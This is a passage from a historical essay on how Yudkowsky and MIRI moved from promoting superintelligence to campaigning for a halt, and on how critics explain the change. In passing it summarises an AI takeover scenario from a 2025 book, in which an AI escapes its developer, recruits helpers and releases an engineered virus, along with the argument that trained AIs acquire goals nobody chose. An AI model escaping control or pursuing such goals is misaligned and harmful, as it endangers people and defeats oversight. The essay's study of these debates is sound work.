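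- **MIRI had more hope of an agreement.** Yudkowsky's article was the most-visited page on TIME's website for a week. The leading AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had spoken publicly about the danger, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had signed a statement about the risk of extinction. When Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, the majority leader opened it by asking everyone there for their probability of doom.

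Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of. In MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the staff hoped governments would "hit the brakes" long enough to find a realistic way forward. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous projects later. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended research on the most advanced AI.

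In 2012 Muehlhauser had said that nobody could enforce a worldwide ban, because AI research needed only a few computers. The most advanced models later came to need thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which inspectors could find. This is a good answer to his objection, but a weaker one if better methods let people train dangerous models on less hardware. The staff thought GPT-4 showed that few such discoveries might be needed, so the limit on hardware would have to fall over time.

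One staff member dissented in the update itself, writing that MIRI was better suited to research than to campaigning. They thought it should aim its arguments at government scientists and the heads of AI companies, because success with regulation seemed unlikely within one to three years. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical work.

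### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

This strategy depended on the public, and Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book for that audience. It came out in September 2025. Their central argument is that companies grow AIs by training them and do not understand the result, so a superintelligence made this way would end up with strange goals that nobody chose. In their view, it would then use the Earth for those goals, and people would die as a side effect. They use evolution to illustrate the point about training, as Soares had in 2018.

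They believe a superintelligent AI would have much the same power that Yudkowsky described in 2000. His plan then was to give the AI a small laboratory, where he expected it to invent molecular nanotechnology within days or weeks. In the book's main story, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it, gathers money and human helpers, and releases an engineered virus. Sable starts with abilities closer to those of existing AIs, and the book presents its story as one of many ways things could go. But both accounts end with a machine that can remake the planet and that nobody outside can stop, an outcome Yudkowsky still counted as success in 2000.

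The authors want an international treaty to put the world's advanced chips under supervision, and they suggest making it illegal to own more than about eight of the most powerful 2024 chips without monitoring. In his 2000 plan, Yudkowsky had hoped one small team would act before any government noticed.

He and Soares still want a future with superintelligence. In 2018 Soares had written that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to AGI wiping everyone out. The 2024 update calls a future without superintelligence "an enormous tragedy". By then both men thought that people at their present level of intelligence should stop trying to make AI safe. They proposed first making some people much more intelligent, perhaps by uploading their minds into computers, and leaving the problem to them.

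Yudkowsky had considered uploading in 2000 and rejected it because he expected AI to be ready sooner. A long halt would remove that objection. But readers of the update argued that uploading was still many decades away. One also doubted that uploaded people would be safe, because even a kind person who lived through millions of subjective years with superhuman power might destroy everyone else by accident. Another reader replied that an uploaded person would at least think more like other people than an AI would, and that people could enhance a varied group slowly so that nobody got too far ahead.

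MIRI kept the same policy going into 2026. In its fundraiser at the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) called the competition to build superintelligence a "suicide race" and planned to enlarge its communications team of about seven people. In January 2026 Yudkowsky took part in a public discussion with Natasha Vita-More, Max More and Anders Sandberg, three transhumanists he had known for decades. He had written to Vita-More in 2000, "We're here to build the superintelligence." According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), his view in the discussion was that everyone dies if anyone builds a "black-box" superintelligence. More, who had doubted in 2000 that AI would suddenly leap ahead of humans, argued that too much caution could also threaten humanity's future. Sandberg thought that several imperfect layers of defence might be enough.

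### Did the warnings speed AI up?

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in the subject and had helped DeepMind raise money when few investors took AGI seriously. Alton's *The end is nigh* also quotes Altman as saying that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for accelerating AGI.

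A *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, recounts how Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit in 2010 and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. According to another *Book review* of the biography, he was comfortable with the investment partly because so few people agreed with it, and he stopped investing by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Tallinn, one of the institute's largest donors, also invested in DeepMind in later rounds.

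The introduction's effect is harder to estimate. Hassabis and Legg already intended to build AGI, and Legg had argued in 2008 that safety-minded people should try to influence whoever got there first. They might have found another investor. If DeepMind had a one-in-four chance of failing without Thiel, and its failure would have set the field back two years, then the introduction would have brought AGI forward by six months on average. But nobody knows either number, and much of the progress happened elsewhere. A group at the University of Toronto started the boom in neural networks in 2012, and Google researchers outside DeepMind invented the transformer in 2017.

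The link to OpenAI is less direct. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Fortune (2023) reports that OpenAI's founders set up a nonprofit in response because they feared Google's lead would grow into a monopoly. Altman, one of the founders, also feared human extinction. Early in 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That May he told Elon Musk in an email, later released in a lawsuit, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first.

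This is Vinge's argument against bans, used as a reason to start a company. The institute's warnings helped persuade Altman that AI mattered enormously, and he drew a conclusion that Yudkowsky had held in 2000. Altman is a good source on why he started OpenAI, but a less reliable judge of who accelerated AGI most, and he was writing about one of his company's fiercest critics. The claim that the warnings made AI arrive sooner overall is therefore conjecture, as is the more hopeful claim that they put the technology in the hands of people who at least knew about the danger.

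In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that nothing else Musk did could make up for the damage OpenAI's launch had done to humanity's chances of survival. He believed that people in the field had been starting to cooperate and that the launch had made them compete over who would own the technology. In a later interview he said, "I did my crying in 2015". A commenter on *What Just Happened*, a retrospective on AI safety, took him to mean that OpenAI's founding had convinced him the situation was hopeless.

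Yudkowsky blames Musk's decision, not the warnings that came before it. That is fair as a judgement of who chose to do what. But if starting OpenAI did as much harm as Yudkowsky believes, even a small part in inspiring it would count heavily against the good his institute has done.

### Thiel and the "Luddites"

Thiel complained to the Oxford Union in January 2023 that the institute had ended up opposing AI. He said that in about 2003 people still had a "positive utopian" view of AI, and the Singularity Institute had pushed for faster progress with a little care. When he met its people again around 2015, they no longer seemed to him to be pushing AI as fast. He said they had gone from "transhumanist" to "Luddite", according to the transcript in the blog post *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023). He then read aloud from "Death with Dignity" as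 confirmation, without mentioning that it had appeared on April Fools' Day.

Thiel's dates are wrong. Yudkowsky had given up on building at full speed by early 2003, nearly three years before Thiel's first large gift. But Thiel's memory of the mood is understandable, because many people at the Summits he helped start wanted the technology soon.

He later made the complaint in religious terms. *EA as Antichrist* reconstructs his argument sympathetically, without endorsing him. In this reconstruction, the Antichrist will promise peace and safety and use the promise to create a stagnant world state. AI is the only promising technology that could prevent stagnation, so people who want a world authority to restrain AI are helping the Antichrist. The New Statesman quotes him as saying that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist". In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he named Yudkowsky as an example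 of the people he meant.

Soares and Yudkowsky deny that they want stagnation. They had already written that a future without superintelligence would be a tragedy, and they propose a halt only until people understand what they are building, whereas Luddites in Thiel's sense would want the technology never to arrive.

Thiel's worry has some basis, because a temporary halt could become permanent. Some readers who welcomed MIRI's new strategy wanted that. One hoped superintelligence would come a century later or never, and another urged people to accept that they are animals who will not live forever. Bourgon himself wrote that regulators might struggle to tell when it was safe to resume. He thought enhancing human intelligence would largely avoid this difficulty, because the risks were much lower and it would be clearer whether it had worked.

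## 2022–2026: how critics and historians explain the change

Thiel explains the change as a story of transhumanists who became Luddites. Yudkowsky says he found a mistake in his own reasoning. Critics point to his habit of confident prediction, a utopian creed he never gave up, or what the institute stood to gain. Each explanation implies something about when the change should have come and who else should have changed, so it can be tested against dated documents.

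### An error found without an experiment

No AI system of 2000–2004 could show what goals a very intelligent machine would have, so none gave Yudkowsky a reason to change his mind. That need not count against his account. His earlier case depended on the argument that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover the correct morality and act on it, and he could have found a flaw in that argument without new data, as a mathematician can in a proof.

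But four years earlier, in late 1998, Bostrom had pointed out that a superintelligence could probably recognise good and bad but might not act on that knowledge, since some very intelligent people are very wicked. Yudkowsky (1998) quoted this objection in a message to the Extropians' list on 6 December and rejected it. Bostrom wanted the builders to give the superintelligence strong moral drives that valued human survival, and to take as many precautions as they had time for. Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer".

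He feared that the builders would choose the wrong values. An AI ordered to preserve humans under a rigid definition of "human" might keep people alive forever and forbid them even to relieve their boredom. Small errors in the starting values might grow as the AI became more intelligent, and he had no idea what the result would be. He therefore wanted an AI that looked for correct answers and had no particular values built in.

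This is close to what he said after 2002 about how hard it is to specify a goal. In 1998 he already believed that giving an AI human values was dangerous, but thought leaving them out was safe. Once he stopped believing that leaving them out was safe, he faced the same difficulty he had raised against Bostrom.

Bostrom (1998) replied the next day. He conceded that a mistake might be fatal, but thought that safeguards could reduce the risk, such as a rule allowing humans or their descendants to democratically overrule the AI's other principles. He also argued for protecting humanity as insurance, because if human life turned out to have great moral value, letting a machine destroy it would be a catastrophe by Yudkowsky's own standards. Even if it were slightly immoral to put human survival first, Bostrom would still do it, "simply because we want to survive".

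Yudkowsky writes in his memoir that almost the same thought occurred to him in 2000 and started him working on safety, but he had already read it in December 1998 without changing course. The exchange also shows that Bostrom held his position before his papers on existential risk. In November 1998 he wrote that different outcomes were possible, and that human choices before the Singularity might decide between them.

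By 2000, the objection Yudkowsky had dismissed in a debate affected Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute. To answer it, Yudkowsky had to design something, and in doing so he learned how much he didn't know. So his account is probably right about which argument failed, but that failure alone does not explain the date of the change.

Research on human error may also have influenced Yudkowsky. In a later dialogue on forecasting, he mentioned that Emil Gilliam, the reader who had questioned his human-like AI design, sent him *Judgment Under Uncertainty* in 2002. The book collects psychological research on the predictable mistakes people make when they estimate chances. It would have given him a reason to distrust confident designers, including himself. The timing fits, but that alone doesn't show that the book changed his mind.

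Finding the error also explains only part of the change. Rejecting the argument gave him reason to withdraw the 85% chance he had given in 1998 to rational goals winning out, but he still had to divide that probability among AIs that kill everyone, AIs that help people and AIs that do neither. He gave nearly all of it to AIs that kill everyone. He needed further claims to justify this, about how fast an AI would improve and why it would want resources, and he had no experiments to support those either.

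In his message *Singularity* (1998), earlier in the exchange with Bostrom, Yudkowsky granted that there would be a real problem if superintelligences were not bound by morality, but he saw no way to find out whether they would be "short of trying it". By 2003 he thought that trying it would probably kill everyone, so he gave up the only test he had proposed and had to rely on argument.

### The track-record objection

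Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* mostly in response to "Death with Dignity". He argued that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserve no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who has thought about the risk for a long time. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential disaster from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middle single-digit percentage. He told readers that he had picked his examples to make a point, and that there was roughly a 50% chance he would later want to correct something.

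Two of his examples are forecasts that were clearly wrong. One was that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and probably destroy humanity, and the other was that the institute's own AI would surpass humans at about the same time. He also cited "So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer", a recruiting page Yudkowsky had written by 2005. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that a new theory might let the project manage with very few people, provided they were brilliant.

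Garfinkel allowed that readers might dispute three others:

- **The sudden jump.** In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement" that reprograms itself and takes off. Hanson asked about economic growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky answered that this could happen only at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology, and that it might take years to reach the critical point. Garfinkel found the supporting reasons weak. One was that a human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, and another was that a small change in brain design separates people from chimpanzees.
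- **The early case for doom.** Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance at around 50% in the early 2010s, when Garfinkel thinks the arguments still had large gaps.
- **Coherence.** In the mid-2010s Yudkowsky relied on the argument that an agent must act as if it maximises a utility function or else waste resources. Later critics replied that this reveals little about how a real AI will behave.

Finally, Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly drawn lessons from these mistakes. When Yudkowsky wrote about his youth, he explained why he had missed the danger of AI but not why his forecasts had failed.

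One defender compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high-school essay, since Yudkowsky had disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. Garfinkel replied in a comment he added to *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* after the discussion. He said that very few people aged about 20 conclude that a new technology will kill everyone within a decade and then start an organisation to deal with it. He added that the forecast was strikingly similar to the one Yudkowsky was making about AI in 2022.

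A forecaster who disowns a forecast may have learned something, but the forecast still counts towards the record. The defence also doesn't cover the recruiting page, which dates from Yudkowsky's mid-twenties. He didn't drop his fear of nanotechnology in 2001 either, since in his 2006 chapter he still wanted AI to arrive first.

Garfinkel was not quite right that Yudkowsky had kept silent. In the dialogue that mentions Gilliam's gift, Yudkowsky quotes his own 1999 estimates that a seed AI would take off in 2020 and that a nanotechnological war would come "before 2015". He says in his defense that hardly anyone in 1999 put probability distributions on forecasts. But he was already attaching percentages to his beliefs about superintelligence in 1998, and he does not explain in the dialogue why he had been so sure about the war.

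The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to Garfinkel's method, writing that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry", because people who never make large claims have no record to attack. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but advised discounting the confidence and keeping the ideas, which many others had since adopted.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the confidence matters when people have to decide what to fund. Suppose that *d* is the chance that AI ends humanity. Work that stops an engineered plague from doing so is useful only if AI doesn't get there first, so

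value of the work = (1 − *d*) × its value if AI were harmless.

The work loses half its value if *d* is 50%, and all but one part in 10,000 if *d* is 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard second-hand as Yudkowsky's. Ngo answered that a funder should divide the money among several worldviews and spend each share on what matters most according to that worldview. One person's overconfidence would then do less damage, though somebody would still have to decide how much to allocate to each worldview.

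Garfinkel originally meant to claim more broadly that Yudkowsky's career followed "some dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief" at every stage, but he dropped this claim because he was not sure he could defend it. The broader claim would explain the change as the replacement of one alarming prediction with another. The two predictions do have the same form, since in both a technology that is nearly here will kill everyone by default and very few people understand this.

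But a taste for drama doesn't explain which way Yudkowsky turned. In his 1999 story, an AI remade the world in five hours and saved everyone, which is about as dramatic as an AI killing everyone. The rule he adopted after 2002, to stop until he knew it was safe to continue, was also an admission of ignorance. Garfinkel noted that pioneers may become attached to their theories, but in 2002 Yudkowsky gave up the theory he was attached to. The track-record objection is therefore better as a reason to doubt his certainty since then than as an explanation of why he changed.

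### One ideology with two faces

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, think the change was much smaller than it looks. They coined the word TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists, in Goertzel's version, look forward to people merging with machines and re-engineering the universe. Rationalism is the movement that grew around LessWrong. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and the longtermists among them give great weight to people who may live in the far future.

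Gebru and Torres published their main paper in 2024. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, presents it on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in the AI field. Gebru and Torres trace the TESCREAL movements back to twentieth-century eugenics.

Torres had already published a popular version in Truthdig in 2023, titled *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Torres argues there that the "doomers", who expect AI to kill everyone, and the "accelerationists", who want it sooner, hope for the same future of abundance, immortality and trillions of people among the stars, and disagree only about how likely AGI is to ruin it. Torres cites Yudkowsky, who was asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI and replied that enough must survive to rebuild the population, because then there would still be "a chance of reaching the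 stars someday".

The institute's documents support this part of the thesis. In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence to end death, and in 2024 MIRI still called a future without superintelligence a tragedy. The thesis also explains how he could reverse his conclusion without leaving his circle, because nearly everyone there already agreed that superintelligence was possible and would decide the future.

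But if the hope stayed the same throughout, it cannot explain why Yudkowsky changed. Goertzel, Kurzweil and Max More had the same hope and did not come to advocate a halt. Torres does suggest a cause, that some people began to worry as "the AGI finish line got closer". This doesn't fit the dates, because Bostrom was worried in 1998 and Yudkowsky by 2002, when nobody had a program anywhere near general intelligence.

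Perhaps the change depended on how close people at the institute thought the Singularity was. In January 2001, Yudkowsky announced his new view of Friendly AI and, in the same message, brought his date for the Singularity forward to 2008, which seems to support Torres. But a year earlier, when he was least worried about the AI itself, he had hoped to reach the Singularity by 2005.

Torres also attributes the fear of AGI partly to concern for the trillions of future people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. By Torres's own account, effective altruists took up that idea in the early 2010s. Bostrom had published a version in 2003, but the reasons Yudkowsky gives for his turn mostly concern people already alive, including a donor who did not want to die and the possible deaths of six billion people.

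In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s and its great influence in Silicon Valley to about 2015. The entry is mainly about where the race to build AGI came from, and the thesis has better support on that question, given Yudkowsky's links to the beginnings of DeepMind and OpenAI. The thesis is more useful as a history of how the ideas spread than as an explanation of why the Singularity Institute reversed its advice.

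The science journalist Adam Becker covers much of the same ground in *More Everything Forever* (2025). Farrell's (2025) review, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, notes that the book opens with Yudkowsky's hopes for humanity, which include immortality and something better than "mansions with robotic servants for everyone". Hendrix (2025) introduced an interview with Becker, *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, by calling such ideas dangerous and unscientific. If the science is wrong, both the hope for superintelligence and the fear of it are unfounded, because both depend on a machine that can remake the planet. But that would not explain why Yudkowsky moved from one mistake to the other.

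A reviewer sympathetic to transhumanism complained that Becker attacks weak versions of the argument about AI risk. Others object to grouping the seven TESCREAL movements at all. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. Brennan grants that pointing out the philosophy behind many Silicon Valley conversations is helpful, but observes that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, both on Torres's list, agree on very little. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, remarked that he had never met a cosmist, though he was supposedly great friends with them. In an article for IEET, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh called the thesis a conspiracy theory that combines philosophies with incompatible principles.

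Hughes and Sennesh overstate their case, because many people did belong to several of these groups. But as Brennan's example shows, a label that covers both Yudkowsky and Andreessen can't explain why they disagree about building AGI, or why Yudkowsky moved from something like Andreessen's position to its opposite. People who accept these ideas can evidently still change their minds about them, as Torres did. Torres told the interviewer R. U. Sirius about encountering transhumanism in the mid-2000s and at first being very critical of it. According to Brennan, Torres later became a longtermist, and then decided that the ideology was deeply harmful.

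### The comparison with religion

Torres also calls transhumanism a secular religion, with a heaven that people build themselves, resurrection for people whose bodies are frozen at death, and AGI as its God, or as a "demon" if it turns on its makers. Farrell's (2023) essay for the Economist, *The Singularity is Nigh!*, takes its title from the street preacher's warning. The essay mentions Yudkowsky's lack of schooling and his Harry Potter story, and a reader objected that neither affects whether his arguments are valid.

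The comparison is fair in places. The young Yudkowsky had his Interim Meaning of Life and trusted a higher mind even if it destroyed him. He told Bostrom that ensuring that superintelligences were kind to humans would be as immoral as torturing children to death. Bostrom answered that Yudkowsky was asking people to engineer their own martyrdom.

All of these come from the years when he wanted to hasten superintelligence. By 2004 he no longer believed that a superior mind must be good, or that people should accept being killed by one. He still believed that the world might end and that a small group could see it coming. The religious comparison therefore fits his earlier view better than his later one.

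Failed forecasts can't have caused Yudkowsky's change of mind, as they have for some religious movements that had to revise their teaching when the world failed to end on the promised day. His dates for the Singularity ran from 2005 to 2025, and he changed his mind in late 2002, before any of them had passed. He might have had to explain the missed dates later if he had not already changed course.

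### Money, status and a lasting role

A more cynical explanation is that the institute could not build an AI but found it could support itself by warning about one. Strong evidence for this would be private letters in which its leaders doubted the danger but thought the warnings useful, or donors who asked for warnings before the institute issued any. Without such evidence, one would at least expect the institute's beliefs to have changed after its funding did.

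Yudkowsky decided to halt work on building superintelligence about three years before Thiel's first large gift. In 2002 the institute depended heavily on Brian Atkins, who had paid for a project to build it. By Yudkowsky's account, admitting that he didn't know how to build a safe AI also lowered his status, and it seems unlikely to have helped him raise money.

The best evidence on the other side is from 2001, when Yudkowsky treated safety as something useful to do until the institute could afford programmers. One person could write about safety without a staff or a working program, and hardly anyone else was doing so. That may well have helped safety grow from a side project into the institute's main work. An organisation that had promised an AI by 2010 and still had nothing else to offer would have struggled to survive.

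The warnings were bringing in millions of dollars by 2020, but nobody could have counted on that in 2002, so the money is weak evidence of a motive. Goertzel is a useful comparison because he held the title of research director at the same institute and kept trying to build AGI. However, he had his own company and project, so his incentives were not identical.

The institutional explanation fits the events of 2024 better than those of 2002. Campaigning for a halt gave MIRI's staff a new purpose after their main research effort had largely failed. But the developments Bourgon cited were real, and an institute can have good reasons for a decision that also keeps it operating.

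### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations are compatible because they cover different parts of the change. Yudkowsky could have found a real error, drawn too confident a conclusion from it, kept his old hopes for the future, and worked at an institute that lasted partly because it had safety work to do. The claim that he never believed in the danger and used it as a pretext conflicts with his own account. His 2003 messages to Hibbard and the SL4 list also count against that claim, because he was making the same argument to readers who mostly had no money to give him.

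These explanations don't establish whether Yudkowsky is right about AI. I. J. Good came to a similar suspicion, though he had no institute to keep open and belonged to none of the seven movements Torres describes.
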